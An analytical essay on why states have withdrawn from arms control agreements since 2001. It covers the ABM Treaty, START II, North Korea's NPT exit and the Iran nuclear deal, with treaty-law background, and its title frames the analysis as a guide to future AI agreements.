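# Why states have abandoned arms control treaties since 2001, and what this predicts for AI agreements

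## How states enter and leave arms control agreements

Arms control agreements are commitments between states about the weapons they may build, test, keep or use. Modern agreements grew out of the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on nuclear tests, long-range missiles and missile defences. Larger groups of states later banned chemical weapons, landmines and cluster munitions (bombs and shells that scatter many small explosives).

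Since 2001, the United States has withdrawn from four arms control agreements, and Russia has left, suspended or disowned six. North Korea has quit the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and five of Russia's neighbours have left the treaty banning landmines. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) points out that this left the two countries without a bilateral limit on such weapons for the first time in decades. Governments now discussing AI agreements would rely on similar promises, so it matters why states abandoned the earlier ones.

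### What the agreements do, and how a state joins

Some agreements limit the number of weapons, as New START did by allowing the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Some ban a type of weapon outright, as the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty did for American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Others mainly make forces visible, such as the Open Skies Treaty, under which members flew unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory.

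Rivals sign arms control treaties because restraint by the other side can be worth more to them than their own freedom of action. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025), a catalogue written for the US Congress, lists the benefits: monitoring gives early warning of cheating, knowledge of the opponent's forces makes military planning easier, and a treaty helps ensure that both sides cut their forces when budgets shrink. It also presents the critics' argument that a state should not restrict itself in exchange for a promise, especially one that nobody can enforce. A government can move from one view to the other even if the treaty stays the same.

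To join a treaty, a government signs it and later ratifies it. Ratification in the United States requires a two-thirds vote of the Senate. The treaty enters into force once enough states, or particular named states, have ratified it. Until then, a signatory is obliged only not to defeat the treaty's purpose. Some signed treaties never enter into force. In 1993 Washington and Moscow signed START II, which would have cut each side to 3,500 deployed strategic warheads. Russia ratified it in 2000, but on conditions that the United States never met, so it never took effect. *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II* (Boese 2002) therefore describes Russia's renunciation of the treaty in June 2002 as more symbolic than substantive.

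### The routes of exit

The orderly way to leave a treaty is to use its withdrawal clause. The state gives notice and is no longer bound after a fixed period. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty this way, sending a diplomatic note in December 2001 and withdrawing six months later. *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer, 2012) explains that a bilateral treaty ends when one party leaves, whereas a multilateral treaty normally continues among the remaining members.

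Suspension means a state stops carrying out its obligations but remains a party to the treaty. Russia suspended New START in February 2023, after the United States had accused it of not complying. The treaty had a withdrawal clause but no provision for suspension. Russia justified the suspension partly by citing a fundamental change of circumstances, which is a ground for suspension in general treaty law. The United States replied that the suspension was illegal and that Russia still had to comply fully.

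A treaty with a fixed term can expire without any state deciding to end it. New START had a ten-year term and allowed a single extension of up to five years, which the parties used in 2021. Drafters seldom plan for how a treaty would end once it has achieved its purpose. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed the exit terms of arms control and environmental agreements, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, and found none that set out particular conditions for ending the whole treaty. Most of the terms dealt with a member that wants to leave before the treaty's goals are met.

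De-ratification is rarer. In November 2023 Russia revoked its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) but kept its signature. The treaty had never entered into force, so Russia had no full membership to withdraw from. The move returned Russia to the same position as the United States, which signed in 1996 but never ratified.

Political commitments are the easiest agreements to leave. The 2015 Iran deal, under which Iran limited its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief, was a political commitment rather than a treaty. A government could leave it without invoking a supreme-interests clause or waiting out a notice period. President Trump announced the American withdrawal on 8 May 2018 and ordered sanctions restored the same day.

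### The supreme-interests clause

Most of the treaties discussed here contain a version of the same clause, which lets a party leave "if it decides that extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject "have jeopardized its supreme interests". An early version appears in the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which requires three months' notice (Hansard, 1963). Of the later treaties with this clause, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) also requires three months' notice, the Chemical Weapons Convention 90 days, and the ABM Treaty and the CTBT six months. Unlike the 1963 treaty, all four require the departing state to describe the extraordinary events in its notice.

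Helfer observes that arms control treaties are unusual in requiring reasons for withdrawal, but the word "decides" matters because they generally let the departing state judge whether its reasons meet the standard. Other parties have no vote, and no court reviews the claim. The United States and North Korea, which regarded each other as menaces, both used this formula within thirteen months. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty* reprints the American note, which cited states and groups seeking weapons of mass destruction and the missiles to deliver them. North Korea cited American hostility (DPRK government, 2003).

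Some lawyers think the clause is stricter than this. Bunn and Timerbaev (2005) call the right to leave the NPT qualified, since a state must first reach the decision that the clause describes. *Interpreting the Withdrawal Clause in Arms Control Treaties* quotes the jurist Schwelb, who accepted that each state interprets the clause for itself but insisted that it do so in good faith. But the treaties appoint no one to judge this. The nearest substitute is the UN Security Council, since the NPT requires a departing state to send it notice and reasons. According to CISAC's *NPT Withdrawal*, the drafters wanted to give the Council time to deal with any exit that threatened the peace. North Korea gave the Council only one day, because it revived a notice it had suspended in 1993.

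A withdrawing state remains legally bound by all its treaty obligations until the notice period ends, and it remains responsible afterwards for breaches it committed as a member. Helfer sees this as a deterrent to states that would otherwise withdraw and immediately build a prohibited weapon. The deterrent is weaker when the weapon would take years to build anyway.

### What the law allows after a breach

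A state that accuses another of cheating has a second legal basis for no longer complying with a treaty. The 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* sets the general rules for agreements between states. (The United States has never ratified it, but treats much of it as customary law.) Article 60 requires a "material breach", which means that a state has unlawfully repudiated the treaty or violated a provision essential to its purpose, so missed paperwork would not normally qualify.

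After a material breach of a bilateral treaty, the other party may terminate the treaty or suspend all or part of it. In a multilateral treaty, the other parties can terminate it only if they agree unanimously. A state acting alone can only suspend it, either towards the violator if the breach has specially affected that state, or towards everyone if the breach "radically changes the position of every party". The last provision suits disarmament, where one state's cheating can endanger all the others.

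Under Article 65, a state alleging a breach must also notify the other parties, give its reasons and, except in urgent cases, wait at least three months. If another party objects, they must seek a peaceful settlement. A government that withdraws under a supreme-interests clause avoids most of this because it doesn't have to prove anything to anyone. A state can use both routes, however. Nielsen and Simpson (2004) cite the view that withdrawal clauses do not remove the other legal grounds. The United States used both against the INF Treaty in 2019, when it suspended its obligations over Russia's alleged breach during the six-month notice period for its withdrawal.

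### The exits since 2001

If a state announced its plan to leave and sent formal notice some time later, the table gives the date of the announcement. "In force" is the year the agreement took effect.

| Agreement | In force | Who left | Announced | Effective | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | 1972 | United States | 13 Dec 2001 | 13 June 2002 | Terrorists and hostile states seeking missiles and weapons of mass destruction |
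| START II | Never (signed 1993) | Russia | 14 June 2002 | 14 June 2002 | American exit from the ABM Treaty and refusal to complete ratification |
| NPT | 1970 | North Korea | 10 Jan 2003 | 11 Jan 2003 by its own account; 10 April 2003 in the general view | American hostility, with the nuclear inspectorate as its tool |
| Iran deal | 2015 | United States | 8 May 2018 | Same day; sanctions fully back in Nov 2018 | Limits that expired, and silence on missiles and Iran's regional conduct |
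| INF Treaty | 1988 | United States | 1 Feb 2019 | 2 Aug 2019 | A Russian missile that broke the range limits |
| INF Treaty | 1988 | Russia (suspension) | 2 Feb 2019 | March 2019 | The American suspension, and alleged American violations |
| Open Skies Treaty | 2002 | United States | 21 May 2020 | 22 Nov 2020 | Russian restrictions on flights |
| Open Skies Treaty | 2002 | Russia | 15 Jan 2021 | 18 Dec 2021 | The American exit, and fear that allies would pass data to Washington |
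| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty | 1992 | Russia (suspension, then withdrawal) | July 2007; May 2023 | 12 Dec 2007; 7 Nov 2023 | NATO's enlargement and its members' failure to ratify an updated treaty |
| CFE Treaty | 1992 | United States and NATO allies (suspension) | 7 Nov 2023 | United States: 7 Dec 2023 | Russia's withdrawal |
| CTBT | Never (signed 1996) | Russia (de-ratification) | Oct 2023 | 2 Nov 2023 | Parity with the United States |
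| Convention on Cluster Munitions | 2010 | Lithuania | July 2024 | 6 March 2025 | The threat from Russia |
| Landmine ban (Ottawa Convention) | 1999 | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Finland | March–April 2025 | Baltic states 27 Dec 2025; Finland 10 Jan 2026; Poland 20 Feb 2026 | The threat from Russia |
| Landmine ban (Ottawa Convention) | 1999 | Ukraine (suspension) | July 2025 | Legality disputed | Russia's invasion |
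| New START | 2011 | Russia (suspension) | 21 Feb 2023 | 28 Feb 2023 | American hostility over Ukraine, and complaints about how the treaty worked |
| New START | 2011 | Both parties (expiry) | None needed | 5 Feb 2026 | The term ran out; Washington wanted a better agreement that included China |

The cases in the table are not independent. Russia justified its steps on START II, the INF Treaty, Open Skies and the CTBT by pointing to something the United States had done or failed to do, and NATO's suspension of the CFE Treaty was a response to Russia's exit. Counting them as separate judgments on arms control would therefore count some disputes twice. The notice periods also made little difference. A state may take back its notice before it takes effect, but none of the withdrawing states here did.

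### Stated reasons and causes

There are three competing explanations for these exits. The first is that the threat has changed, and a new weapon or enemy has made the old limits dangerous. A state that never joined the treaty can also create this danger by building weapons the treaty forbids its members to build. The second is an alleged violation, where a party believes its rival is cheating and sees no point in complying alone. The third is domestic politics. A new leader or governing party may dislike the agreement or want credit for ending it, whatever the other side is doing.

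The reasons a government states in its withdrawal notice may differ from the causes without which it would have stayed. The supreme-interests clause gives governments a motive to blur the two, because it requires them to cite extraordinary events connected with the treaty's subject. Withdrawal notices will therefore tend to overstate threats and violations and leave out domestic politics, such as a lost election. Ahlström's *Withdrawal from arms control treaties* compares the American exit from the ABM Treaty with North Korea's from the NPT and finds none of the official arguments persuasive. The duty to explain did not restrain either state. In his account, the United States left because its planned missile defences would have broken the ABM Treaty, and North Korea left after it had already broken the NPT.

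A state's conduct is better evidence of why it left, beginning with the timing of its exit. If a threat drove the exit, the exit should come soon after the threat appears, whoever is in office. If the threat or violation is years old and only the government has changed recently, domestic politics is the more likely cause. Timing alone can mislead, though, because a new government may take old evidence more seriously than its predecessor did.

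It also matters whether anyone offered a remedy and gave it a real chance to work. A state worried about a new threat can ask to amend the treaty, as Article XIV of the ABM Treaty allowed. A state that wants its rival back in compliance will name the violation, say what would fix it, and stay in the treaty if the rival does so. Demands that the other side could never accept, or a deadline of a few weeks after years of patience, suggest that the government had already decided to leave. A refusal by the accused state is also evidence. For example, if Russia rejected a workable inspection of a suspect missile, that would strengthen the case that the violation explains the withdrawal.

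The other parties' reactions help show whether a violation explains a state's withdrawal, especially the reactions of allies that have access to the same intelligence and face the same danger. If they reject the accusation, it looks weaker. If they accept it but stay in the treaty, as most European members of Open Skies did in 2020, the violation may well have been real, but it cannot have been sufficient to cause the withdrawal, and something particular to the departing state must explain why it left.

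The last piece of evidence is what the state did after it left. A government that promptly builds or deploys what the treaty banned was probably constrained by it. One that does nothing for years may have wanted to leave regardless of what the treaty banned, although weapons programmes can be slow, so it is risky to judge early. In the ABM case, this evidence came unusually quickly. The American withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. The Acronym Institute's *US Withdrawal from ABM Treaty/Russia Withdrawal from START II* (2002) reproduces an article from 14 June in which Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Wolfowitz announced that work on interceptor silos in Alaska would begin the next day.

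## The ABM Treaty, START II and North Korea's exit from the NPT, 2001–2003

### Why two rivals limited their defences

The ABM Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972, restricted weapons that shoot down long-range missiles. It barred both countries from defending their whole territory. Each could protect its capital and one field of intercontinental missiles, with up to 100 interceptors at each, until a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site per country. The Soviet Union chose Moscow, and the United States chose a missile field in North Dakota. *Missile Defense Reckoning is Coming* (Dodge, 2020) reports that the North Dakota site operated only from October 1975 to February 1976, when Congress stopped paying for it. The treaty also banned the development and testing of defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers, and the transfer of defences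 to other countries.

In the preamble to the 1972 ABM Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union called limits on missile defences "a substantial factor in curbing the race in strategic offensive arms" (University of Minnesota Human Rights Library). Each side deterred the other by keeping enough warheads to retaliate after a surprise attack. If one side built a defence that could stop the surviving warheads, the other would want more missiles.

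Suppose a country has 1,000 warheads, expects a surprise attack to destroy 90 per cent of them, and wants 100 to reach the attacker in reply. Without defences, 1,000 is just enough. If its rival builds 100 interceptors, each able to stop one warhead half the time, only about 50 of the 100 surviving warheads get through. To get 100 through, the country now needs 150 survivors, and therefore an arsenal of 1,500. A cautious planner who doesn't know how well the interceptors work might assume that all of them hit, and ask for 2,000. The 100 interceptors would then have led to 1,000 extra warheads, which the rival must fear could be used in a first strike.

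Dodge, an analyst at the National Institute for Public Policy, thinks history refutes this reasoning. The Soviet stockpile grew from about 15,000 warheads in 1972 to more than 40,000 in the mid-1980s, although the treaty kept American defences negligible. Dodge also cites a senior Soviet officer's view that the treaty left room for a larger offensive arsenal, and another analyst's argument that it spared Moscow an expensive competition in defences. The figures show that limiting defences was not enough to end the arms race. They are weaker evidence that the limits were useless, because nobody knows how many warheads Moscow would have built against a large American defence. The accompanying agreement on offensive weapons also froze the number of launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, so both sides could keep adding warheads.

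### The American withdrawal

President George W. Bush announced the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty on 13 December 2001, three months after the attacks of September 11. In *Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (Bush, 2001), he argued that the hostility behind the treaty had disappeared with the Soviet Union. He said the greatest threats now came from terrorists and "rogue states", Washington's term for hostile governments such as North Korea's and Iran's. In the diplomatic note, which the Arms Control Association reprints, the United States described its relationship with Russia as "cooperative rather than adversarial".

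Bush did not accuse Russia of cheating in either text, so an alleged violation does not explain the US exit in 2001. The Soviet Union had earlier breached the ABM Treaty by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, and the United States protested in the 1980s but remained a party.

The administration argued that a limited defence could work against a small arsenal, though not a large one. A hundred interceptors could not stop thousands of Russian warheads, but a few might stop a North Korean attack. If each interceptor independently had a 50 per cent chance of hitting, firing four at each of five warheads would stop all five about 72 per cent of the time. The threat of retaliation might not deter a desperate dictator or a terrorist group with no territory to retaliate against. Yet the treaty banned any nationwide defence, even one too small to matter to Russia.

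The United States had also tried to change the treaty before leaving it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Day the Earth Didn't Stand Still* says that Bill Clinton's administration sought amendments to permit a limited national missile defence, but Russia did not agree. Bush discussed the treaty with Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, for months and proposed that both countries leave together. When Russia declined, the United States withdrew under the terms of the treaty's exit clause. The Bush administration believed it could not let an agreement with a former enemy keep the country exposed to new enemies.

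American conduct after the exit supports part of this case. In the article reproduced by the Acronym Institute, Wolfowitz described that week's test of an interceptor fired from a Navy destroyer and an upcoming test of an airborne laser. The treaty had barred sea-based and air-based defences against long-range missiles.

The main system the United States later built is harder to use as evidence. Acton (2021), a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, points out in *The U.S. Exit From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty...* that it consists of 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, whereas the treaty allowed 100 in North Dakota. He thinks a North Dakota site would have worked about as well against North Korea. He may be right about the engineering, but Article I banned a defence of the whole country wherever the interceptors stood, so the United States would still have needed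 Russian consent or a generous reading of the text.

### The campaign before September 11

Republicans had been pressing for a national missile defence for years. They promised one in the "Contract with America", their platform for the 1994 congressional elections, and won both houses. In July 1998 a bipartisan commission under Donald Rumsfeld, later Bush's defence secretary, unanimously found that the missile threat was "broader, more mature" than intelligence agencies had reported, according to a U.S. House of Representatives committee report. North Korea fired a long-range rocket over Japan the following month. The Heritage Foundation's *What People Are Saying About Missile Defense for America* records that eight senators that autumn endorsed the argument that the ABM Treaty had lapsed when the Soviet Union dissolved.

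By then many Democrats supported missile defence too. In March 1999 the Senate voted 97–3 for a bill making it national policy to deploy a missile defence system, and the House passed its own version by 317–105, according to the Heritage Foundation's *White House Steps Back from National Missile Defense*. Clinton signed the law but said it did not settle whether to deploy. In September 2000 he left that decision to the next president, after weighing the technology, threat, cost and effect on arms control.

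The Arms Control Association's *Clinton NMD Decision Welcomed Abroad, Reactions at Home Are Mixed* reports that Bush, as a candidate, had promised a missile defence at the "earliest possible date" and had spoken of leaving the ABM Treaty if Russia would not amend it. In April 2001, according to the association's *Bush Pushes New Strategic Framework, Missile Defenses*, a senior State Department official told the Danish parliament that the treaty would have to be "replaced, eliminated, or changed in a fundamental way".

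The Bush administration already wanted to leave the ABM Treaty before September 11, but the attacks made leaving easier to defend, even though the hijackers used airliners, which no missile interceptor was designed to stop. The North Korean threat explains why both parties wanted some missile defence by 1999, but not why Clinton kept negotiating while Bush withdrew within a year of taking office. The change of president, together with Russia's refusal to amend the treaty, explains that better. Domestic opponents, including Senator Joe Biden and 32 House members who sued over the president's power to leave without Congress, did not stop the withdrawal.

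### Russia's reply and the Moscow Treaty

Putin called the US decision to leave the ABM Treaty "mistaken" but said it did not threaten Russia's security, since Russia had long been able to overcome missile defences. In the same statement, which Russia's UN ambassador circulated in a *Letter dated 13 December 2001* (Lavrov, 2001), Putin asked for a legally binding agreement to cut each side to between 1,500 and 2,200 warheads. The White House welcomed the statement the same day. After a decade of economic decline, Russia had little power to punish the United States for leaving and good reasons to seek a new treaty.

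Russia's formal retaliation was to renounce START II on 14 June 2002, the day after the American exit from the ABM Treaty took effect. Its parliament had prepared for this in the law ratifying START II, which made such an exit a ground for leaving. The Arms Control Association's *START II Resolution of Ratification* reprints the law.

The main loss was START II's ban on land-based missiles with several warheads. Such missiles are tempting targets because an attacker can destroy many warheads with one or two of its own, which gives their owner a reason to fire them early in a crisis. But Russia had a reason unrelated to the ABM Treaty to give up START II. Boese explains that Russia had long thought the ban unfair, since it relied on these missiles more than the United States did and would have had to build many expensive single-warhead missiles to keep up. Without START II, it could keep its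 old missiles in service.

The two presidents had already signed a replacement on 24 May 2002. The Moscow Treaty limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads, nearly two-thirds below the levels at the time. Bush had intended to make such cuts anyway and was prepared to make them without Russia, according to the letter accompanying the treaty in the U.S. Senate's *The Moscow Treaty* (2002). Putin wanted them in a binding document that would outlast both presidents.

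The resulting Moscow Treaty required little of either party. Each could choose which weapons to cut, and could meet the limit by moving warheads from missiles into storage. The treaty added no new inspections because the parties relied on those under the original START treaty, which was due to expire in December 2009. The limit applied from 31 December 2012, the same day the Moscow Treaty would expire unless the parties extended it. A party could leave on three months' notice without citing extraordinary events. Russia also wanted a statement that American defences would not undermine its deterrent, but the United States refused.

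### Did the exit cause an arms race?

On 1 March 2018 Putin presented new nuclear weapons as a response to the American exit from the ABM Treaty and the missile defences that followed. They included a heavy missile called Sarmat, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, a nuclear-powered underwater drone and Avangard, a glider that a rocket releases at high speed and that then manoeuvres towards its target. According to the transcript in RFE/RL's *Putin's 'State Of The Nation' Speech*, he complained that nobody had listened to Russia's warnings: "So listen now." He also said the weapons were not left over from the Soviet Union. Russia held a presidential election less than three weeks later, and Brookings' *Putin on the nukes* interprets the speech as aimed mainly at voters.

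Acton accepts Putin's account of the cause. He argues that American defences work too poorly to protect the country but still worry Russia and China, which fear what the United States might build later. The interceptors had hit their targets in 11 of 19 tests, and no test had involved several missiles at once. His main evidence about Russia is the timing of the glider's first test, which he dates to about 2004, two years after the exit.

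That date is wrong, because Soviet engineers were working on such gliders in the 1980s and the vehicle flew twice in 1990. CSIS's *Avangard* reports that the manufacturer restarted the project in the mid-1990s, when the ABM Treaty was still in force. So Putin's claim that the weapons owed little to Soviet programmes is false for the glider, and the American exit from the treaty cannot have caused its invention.

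But the glider's early history is also tied to American missile defence. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2016) traces the intensive Soviet work on hypersonic weapons to the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's 1983 missile shield plan. In 1987 Soviet leaders approved a package of countermeasures, including gliders, largely in case arms reductions failed or the United States left the ABM Treaty. The United States left the treaty in 2002, and Russia flew the glider again in February 2004. The Moscow Times (2020) dates the serious revival of investment to that year.

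Costlow (2021), in *The Folly of Limiting U.S. Missile Defenses for Nuclear Arms Control*, doubts that Russia ever feared U.S. missile defences. Russian officials warned that the end of the ABM Treaty would bring down other arms agreements, then signed the Moscow Treaty three weeks before the exit took effect and New START eight years later. They also boasted at home that their missiles could defeat any defence. Costlow concludes that the complaints were a way to extract concessions. The treaties are good evidence against the most dire predictions, since deployed arsenals shrank for years after 2002. The boasts are weaker evidence that Russia was unafraid, because it could be confident about current defences while it was paying for countermeasures and still worry about future ones.

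The exit probably helped revive the glider, whose main advantage for Russia is that it can evade defences. It is impossible to know whether Russia would have built it anyway, but the Russian nuclear specialist Pavel Podvig (PONARS Eurasia, 2019) reports that few of its tests succeeded and that Russia nearly cancelled it around 2015. Less is known about the origins of the cruise missile and the underwater drone, and Putin's word is weak evidence for either.

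The American exit from the ABM Treaty also affected China, which had never been a party to it. China's arsenal was much smaller than Russia's, so even a modest American defence mattered more to China. As evidence of the effect, Acton points to China's multiple-warhead missiles and its two tests in 2021 of a glider launched from orbit, though China had other reasons to expand its forces.

Two of the assumptions behind the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty have since failed. Bush expected friendship with Russia to last, but Russia suspended the CFE Treaty in 2007 and invaded Ukraine in 2014 and 2022. For two decades, American governments also promised that their homeland defences were not meant to stop Russian or Chinese missiles. In January 2025, President Trump ordered work on a much larger shield, now called Golden Dome, against attacks from major powers as well as smaller ones. He could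 drop the earlier promise because it was a policy, not a treaty obligation.

### North Korea leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Bush administration also inherited an agreement with North Korea. North Korea had joined the NPT in 1985, promising not to build nuclear weapons. In 1992 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, found signs that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared. The agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, and in March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. After talks with the United States, it suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect.

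The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework in October 1994. North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium reactors and its reprocessing plant (which extracts plutonium from used fuel), let inspectors monitor the freeze, and remain in the NPT. The United States agreed to arrange for two power reactors less suited to making bomb material, by a target date of 2003, and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year in the meantime. The Framework was a political commitment, and Clinton did not submit it to the Senate. Republicans won Congress a few weeks later, and many of them opposed funding the agreement. The freeze held, but oil deliveries often ran late, and builders did not pour the first concrete for the new reactors until August 2002.

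Bush came to office sceptical of the deal and wanted a wider one that also covered missiles and conventional forces. In January 2002 he named North Korea, with Iran and Iraq, as part of an "axis of evil". That October an American envoy, James Kelly, told officials in Pyongyang that the United States knew of a secret programme to enrich uranium, a second route to a bomb. The Americans reported that the North Koreans had admitted it, but North Korea later denied both the programme and the admission.

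Later evidence supported the accusation. Pakistan's president confirmed that the engineer A. Q. Khan had supplied North Korea with centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and in 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a plant with about 2,000 of them. The Framework committed North Korea to carry out a 1992 agreement with South Korea that banned enrichment. The programme's progress by 2002 is less certain. In 2007 American intelligence officials had high confidence that North Korea had pursued enrichment, but only moderate confidence that the effort was continuing.

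In November 2002 the United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments. In December North Korea removed the seals from its plutonium plants and expelled the inspectors, and on 10 January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the NPT. These steps increased the immediate danger, because the frozen site held about 8,000 used fuel rods with enough plutonium for several weapons, while enrichment might have taken years to yield a bomb.

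North Korea counted the time that had already run on its 1993 notice and claimed to be free of the treaty the day after it announced its withdrawal. But the NPT has no provision for pausing a notice and resuming it almost ten years later, so other governments could treat the announcement as a new notice. Some also doubted that a state could escape its obligations by leaving after it had broken them. Treaty members never agreed on whether North Korea was still a member, and at their meeting in spring 2003 the chairman kept its nameplate in his own custody so that they would not have to decide.

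The evidence fits more than one explanation of the exit. American policy had become more hostile, as North Korea complained, and the change of president had weakened the Framework before the enrichment dispute ended it. But North Korea had been suspected of breaking the NPT since 1992, and had sought a second route to a bomb while the first was frozen. In its withdrawal statement, it promised to use its nuclear programme only for peaceful purposes such as electricity, but it declared in February 2005 that it had made nuclear weapons, and tested one on 9 October 2006.

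The UN Security Council discussed North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT in April 2003 but took no action. In October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test, the Council imposed sanctions and demanded that it retract the withdrawal. North Korea refused and carried out five more nuclear tests between 2009 and 2017.

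## The Iran nuclear deal: a non-binding agreement and its collapse, 2015–2026

The Security Council began to sanction Iran in 2006, the same year it imposed sanctions on North Korea. Iran had hidden a uranium enrichment programme from inspectors for almost two decades, but unlike North Korea it stayed in the NPT and maintained that its aims were peaceful. On 14 July 2015, Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), known as the Iran deal, with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. Nobody signed it, and it created no legal obligations. Its collapse is therefore a test of whether non-binding agreements break more easily than treaties.

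### The bargain in numbers

Natural uranium contains about seven atoms of uranium-235, the kind that can sustain a nuclear explosion, in every thousand. Centrifuges enrich it by removing the other atoms. Power reactors typically need 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235 and weapons about 90 per cent, but a country with a large stock of reactor-grade uranium has already done most of the work of making bomb material. Starting from 1,000 atoms, a plant has to remove about 809 to reach 3.67 per cent, another 156 to reach 20 per cent, 23 more to reach 60 per cent, and only 4 more to reach 90 per cent. Real plants lose some uranium-235 along the way, but most of the removal still happens in the early stages.

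The negotiators therefore limited the enrichment level, the stockpile and the number of centrifuges together. The limits below come from *Annex I*, the deal's nuclear annex, which the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS) publishes. They applied from 16 January 2016, when the deal took effect.

| Subject | Commitment | End date |
|---|---|---|
| Operating centrifuges at Natanz, the main enrichment plant | No more than 5,060, all of the oldest type | January 2026 |
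| Enrichment level | No more than 3.67 per cent | January 2031 |
| Enriched uranium | No more than 300 kg, in the form of uranium hexafluoride gas | January 2031 |
| Fordow, a plant inside a mountain | No uranium, and no more than 1,044 centrifuges | January 2031 |
| Extracting plutonium from used fuel | None | January 2031 |
| Centrifuge parts | Continuous surveillance | January 2036 |
| Uranium ore concentrate | Monitoring of all production | January 2041 |

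American officials estimated that before the deal Iran could have made enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in two to three months. The deal's limits were meant to lengthen this "breakout time" to at least a year for the first ten years. Breakout time covers only making the uranium, and building a working warhead would take longer.

Iran had to act before it received any sanctions relief. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the IAEA certified by January 2016 that Iran had eliminated 98 per cent of its uranium stockpile and removed more than 13,000 centrifuges, two-thirds of its total. Iran had also removed the core of its Arak reactor, which could have produced plutonium for weapons.

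Iran agreed to accept between 130 and 150 designated inspectors and to let them visit Natanz daily. For a suspect site that Iran had not declared, the annex gave Iran and the IAEA 14 days to agree on access. If they failed, a commission of the parties had 7 days to advise on a solution, and Iran had 3 more to carry it out. Five of the commission's eight members could decide, so the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU could outvote Iran, Russia and China.

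In return, the EU changed its legislation to end its bans on Iranian oil, banking and shipping. The United States kept most of its own trade embargo but stopped applying "secondary" sanctions, which punish foreign companies for doing business with Iran. The American president did this only by waiving existing laws, a few months at a time, and promised to ask Congress for permanent changes after eight years. The sanctions laws were not repealed, so a later president could apply them again.

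### Why Obama did not seek a treaty

A treaty would have needed 67 votes in the Senate, where Republicans held 54 of the 100 seats and opposed the deal. On 9 March 2015, four months before the negotiations ended, Senator Tom Cotton and 46 other Republican senators published a letter to Iran's leaders. They warned that if Congress did not approve a deal, the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen".

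Congress insisted on reviewing the deal through the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act, which required President Barack Obama to submit the deal and withhold sanctions waivers while Congress considered it. Jaffer (2019), in *Elements of Its Own Demise*, describes how Obama first threatened to veto the act, then gave way as Democrats joined its supporters. Jaffer, a critic of the deal, was the act's chief drafter as a Senate lawyer. The Senate passed the act 98–1 and the House 400–25.

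The deal needed less support in Congress under the act than it would have needed as a treaty. Congress could pass a resolution of disapproval, but Obama could veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. This meant that 34 senators, enough to block a treaty, were enough to save the deal. In September 2015 the House voted 269–162 against the deal, and 58 senators tried to force a vote on disapproval, two short of the 60 needed. The deal survived with the support of 42 senators, 25 fewer than a treaty would have required.

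Secretary of State John Kerry told a House committee that it had become "physically impossible" to get a treaty through the Senate. Jaffer replies that the Senate approved 13 treaties between 2009 and 2014, including New START. That refutes the general claim, but Jaffer accepts that Kerry had counted the votes on Iran correctly.

In November 2015 the State Department told Mike Pompeo, then a Republican congressman, that the nuclear deal, known as the JCPOA, was "not a treaty or an executive agreement" (Weybrecht, 2015, *State Department Affirms That Iran Deal Is Only a Political Commitment*). An executive agreement is a binding agreement that a president makes without the Senate's consent. The department argued that the deal's success would depend on inspections and on America's ability to restore sanctions, whatever the document's legal force.

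Two law professors, Bruce Ackerman and David Golove, had argued that a later president could not simply repudiate the deal. Opinio Juris' *State Department Confirms that Senators Rubio and Cotton were Right* (2015) treated the letter as settling the question against them. Weybrecht's reasoning is hard to fault. Congress had given presidents discretion to waive the sanctions, and the review act only delayed its use. Obama chose to waive them, but his successor could still stop doing so.

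Iran may have understood the commitment differently. The text calls the measures "voluntary", but it also spells out the American concessions in detail and would have required president after president to renew the waivers. Jaffer cites the law professor Michael Ramsey, who notes that some Iranian officials spoke as if the deal were binding. It was also unusual. Jaffer draws on a survey of 57 major American arms control and nonproliferation agreements, of which 54 were legally binding and only the Iran deal was unsigned. (The 1994 Agreed Framework with North Korea was non-binding too, but it had signatures.)

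### What the Security Council made binding

Six days after the deal, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* gave part of it legal force. UN members must carry out the Council's decisions, so a resolution's wording determines what it requires of them. The Council "endorses" the JCPOA, "urges" its full implementation and "calls upon" states to support it, none of which obliged the United States to keep waiving its own sanctions.

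The resolution is binding where the Council "decides". The Council decided to end its earlier sanctions once the IAEA confirmed Iran's first steps, and to replace them with temporary restrictions on trade in arms and missile technology. It also decided that the resolution would lapse in October 2025. The wording on Iran's own missile work was weaker. The Council only "called upon" Iran to refrain from work on missiles designed to carry nuclear weapons, whereas a 2010 resolution had prohibited such work outright.

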